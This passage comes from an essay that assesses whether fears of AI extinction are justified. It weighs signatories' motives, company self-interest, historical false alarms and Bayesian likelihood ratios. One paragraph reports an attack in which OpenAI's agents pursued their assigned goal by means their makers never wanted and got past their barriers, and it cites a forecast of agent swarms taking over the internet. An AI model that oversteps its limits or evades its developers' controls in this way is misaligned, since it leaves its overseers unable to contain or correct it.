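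Congress had passed nothing by early December, eleven weeks after the first essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Why the alarm has lasted

Information cascades are fragile, so if the 2023 signatories had merely been copying one another, the alarm about AI should have faded within a year or two. Instead, it has spread among people who can see unreleased models, which is evidence against that explanation.

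The fear that AI could cause extinction has lasted three years, but this is only moderate evidence that it is justified. Nobody who warned of extinction in 2023 gave a date, so nothing that has happened since could have refuted them. Browning's earthquake scare, by contrast, ended on the day he had named, and the Y2K scare ended within weeks of the New Year. A mistaken fear can also last much longer than three years. Landau-Taylor estimates that people take 20 or 30 years to lose interest in a predicted apocalypse.

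The later warnings are not independent of the earlier ones either, since Amodei and Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023 and called for a slower pace in 2026. Newer voices may come from a selected group. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, observes that Anthropic's sense of doom attracts talent. If people who fear AI go to work there, fear will be common among its staff whatever the models are like.

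The Hugging Face attack differs from the other evidence because it concerns the machines themselves. One step in the 2023 argument was that a capable system might pursue its assigned goal by means its makers never wanted and get past their barriers. OpenAI's agents did both. They did not try to harm humanity, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the whole internet, but that is a forecast. The attack makes one step of the extinction argument more credible, but not the later steps.

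### Do companies gain from frightening people?

The table lists the motives of those who warned about AI as disputed. Critics mainly suspect the company leaders. Newton, who thinks people should take the warnings seriously, says critics can reasonably accuse these leaders of marketing, shifting the blame and regulatory capture, among other things. Warning that a product might end the world can work as marketing because it makes the product sound powerful enough to be worth paying for.

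Their behaviour since then has not always helped. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and remarks that he was not concerned enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The sale went ahead on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised this way. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, which had listed Amodei among its prominent supporters in 2023, led a public statement criticising the company's risk-taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories.

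Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. The company also delayed training its next model by six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is weaker evidence of sincerity than the biologists' halt in 1974.

There are good replies to the charge of self-interest. Hubinger was saying much the same in 2022, before Claude existed and when Anthropic had far less to sell. Warnings also do the companies some harm. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, which a company hoping for convenient rules would probably not want. When they introduced it, Sanders cited the leaders' own admissions that they do not fully understand the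 technology.

The biologists also had self-interested motives. Many at Asilomar hoped that writing their own rules would keep Congress from writing harsher ones, but they still described the state of the evidence honestly.

If self-interest would have led a leader to warn of extinction whether or not the risk was real, that warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. The warnings from Hinton, Bengio, Russell and many other academics would still count. Self-interest also affects the people who reassure the public, since investors in AI gain more when customers are calm than when they are frightened.

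### Six per cent, ten or thirty-four

How much should the 2023 surge have changed the mind of someone who knew nothing else about AI? Take the starting point used earlier, that one major new technology in twenty carries a catastrophic danger. The odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the surge:

| Likelihood ratio of the surge | Odds afterwards | Probability that the danger is real |
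|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 to 19 | about 6% |
| 2 | 2 to 19 | about 10% |
| 10 | 10 to 19 | about 34% |

The starting figure happens to match the median in the 2022 survey, but it should not be based on that survey, which records the opinions of the same community that raised the alarm. Starting from the survey would count those opinions twice.

Even if dangerous AI were certain to set off a surge of warnings like this one, a likelihood ratio of 10 would mean that harmless AI would set one off only 10% of the time, and a ratio of 2 would mean 50% of the time.

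A false alarm could fairly easily have arisen in 2023. The idea of machines taking control was more than seventy years old and familiar from films, and a chatbot that astonished the public would have revived it whether or not AI was dangerous. Most of the signatures showed few signs of independent judgment, and some belonged to company leaders with something to sell. None of the signatories could point to a measurement like the polyoma test. Even if AI were harmless, the chance of such a surge was very likely at least one in ten, so a ratio of 10 looks too high.

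Other facts make a ratio of 1.2 look too low. The anonymous survey of 2022 recorded the same fear before the surge, and Hinton and Bengio gave reasons for changing their minds. Inventors of a technology also don't normally say that it might kill everyone. If the chance of a surge were 80 per cent when AI is dangerous and 40 per cent when it is harmless, the ratio would be 2. Those percentages are guesses, but they fit the record better than either extreme.

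The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. With a ratio of 2, somebody who began at 1 per cent would end at about 2 per cent, and somebody who began at 20 per cent would end at 33 per cent. Each later piece of evidence multiplies the odds again. A person at about 10 per cent, or odds of 2 to 19, who thinks the Hugging Face attack was twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not would move to odds of 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent.

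All these figures are for the chance that the danger is real, not the chance of a catastrophe. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks the risk depends mostly on what developers and governments do. The biologists of 1974 and the programmers of 1999 acted on the same assumption. An alarm can therefore raise the estimated chance that the danger is real and, if people respond well, lower the chance of a catastrophe.
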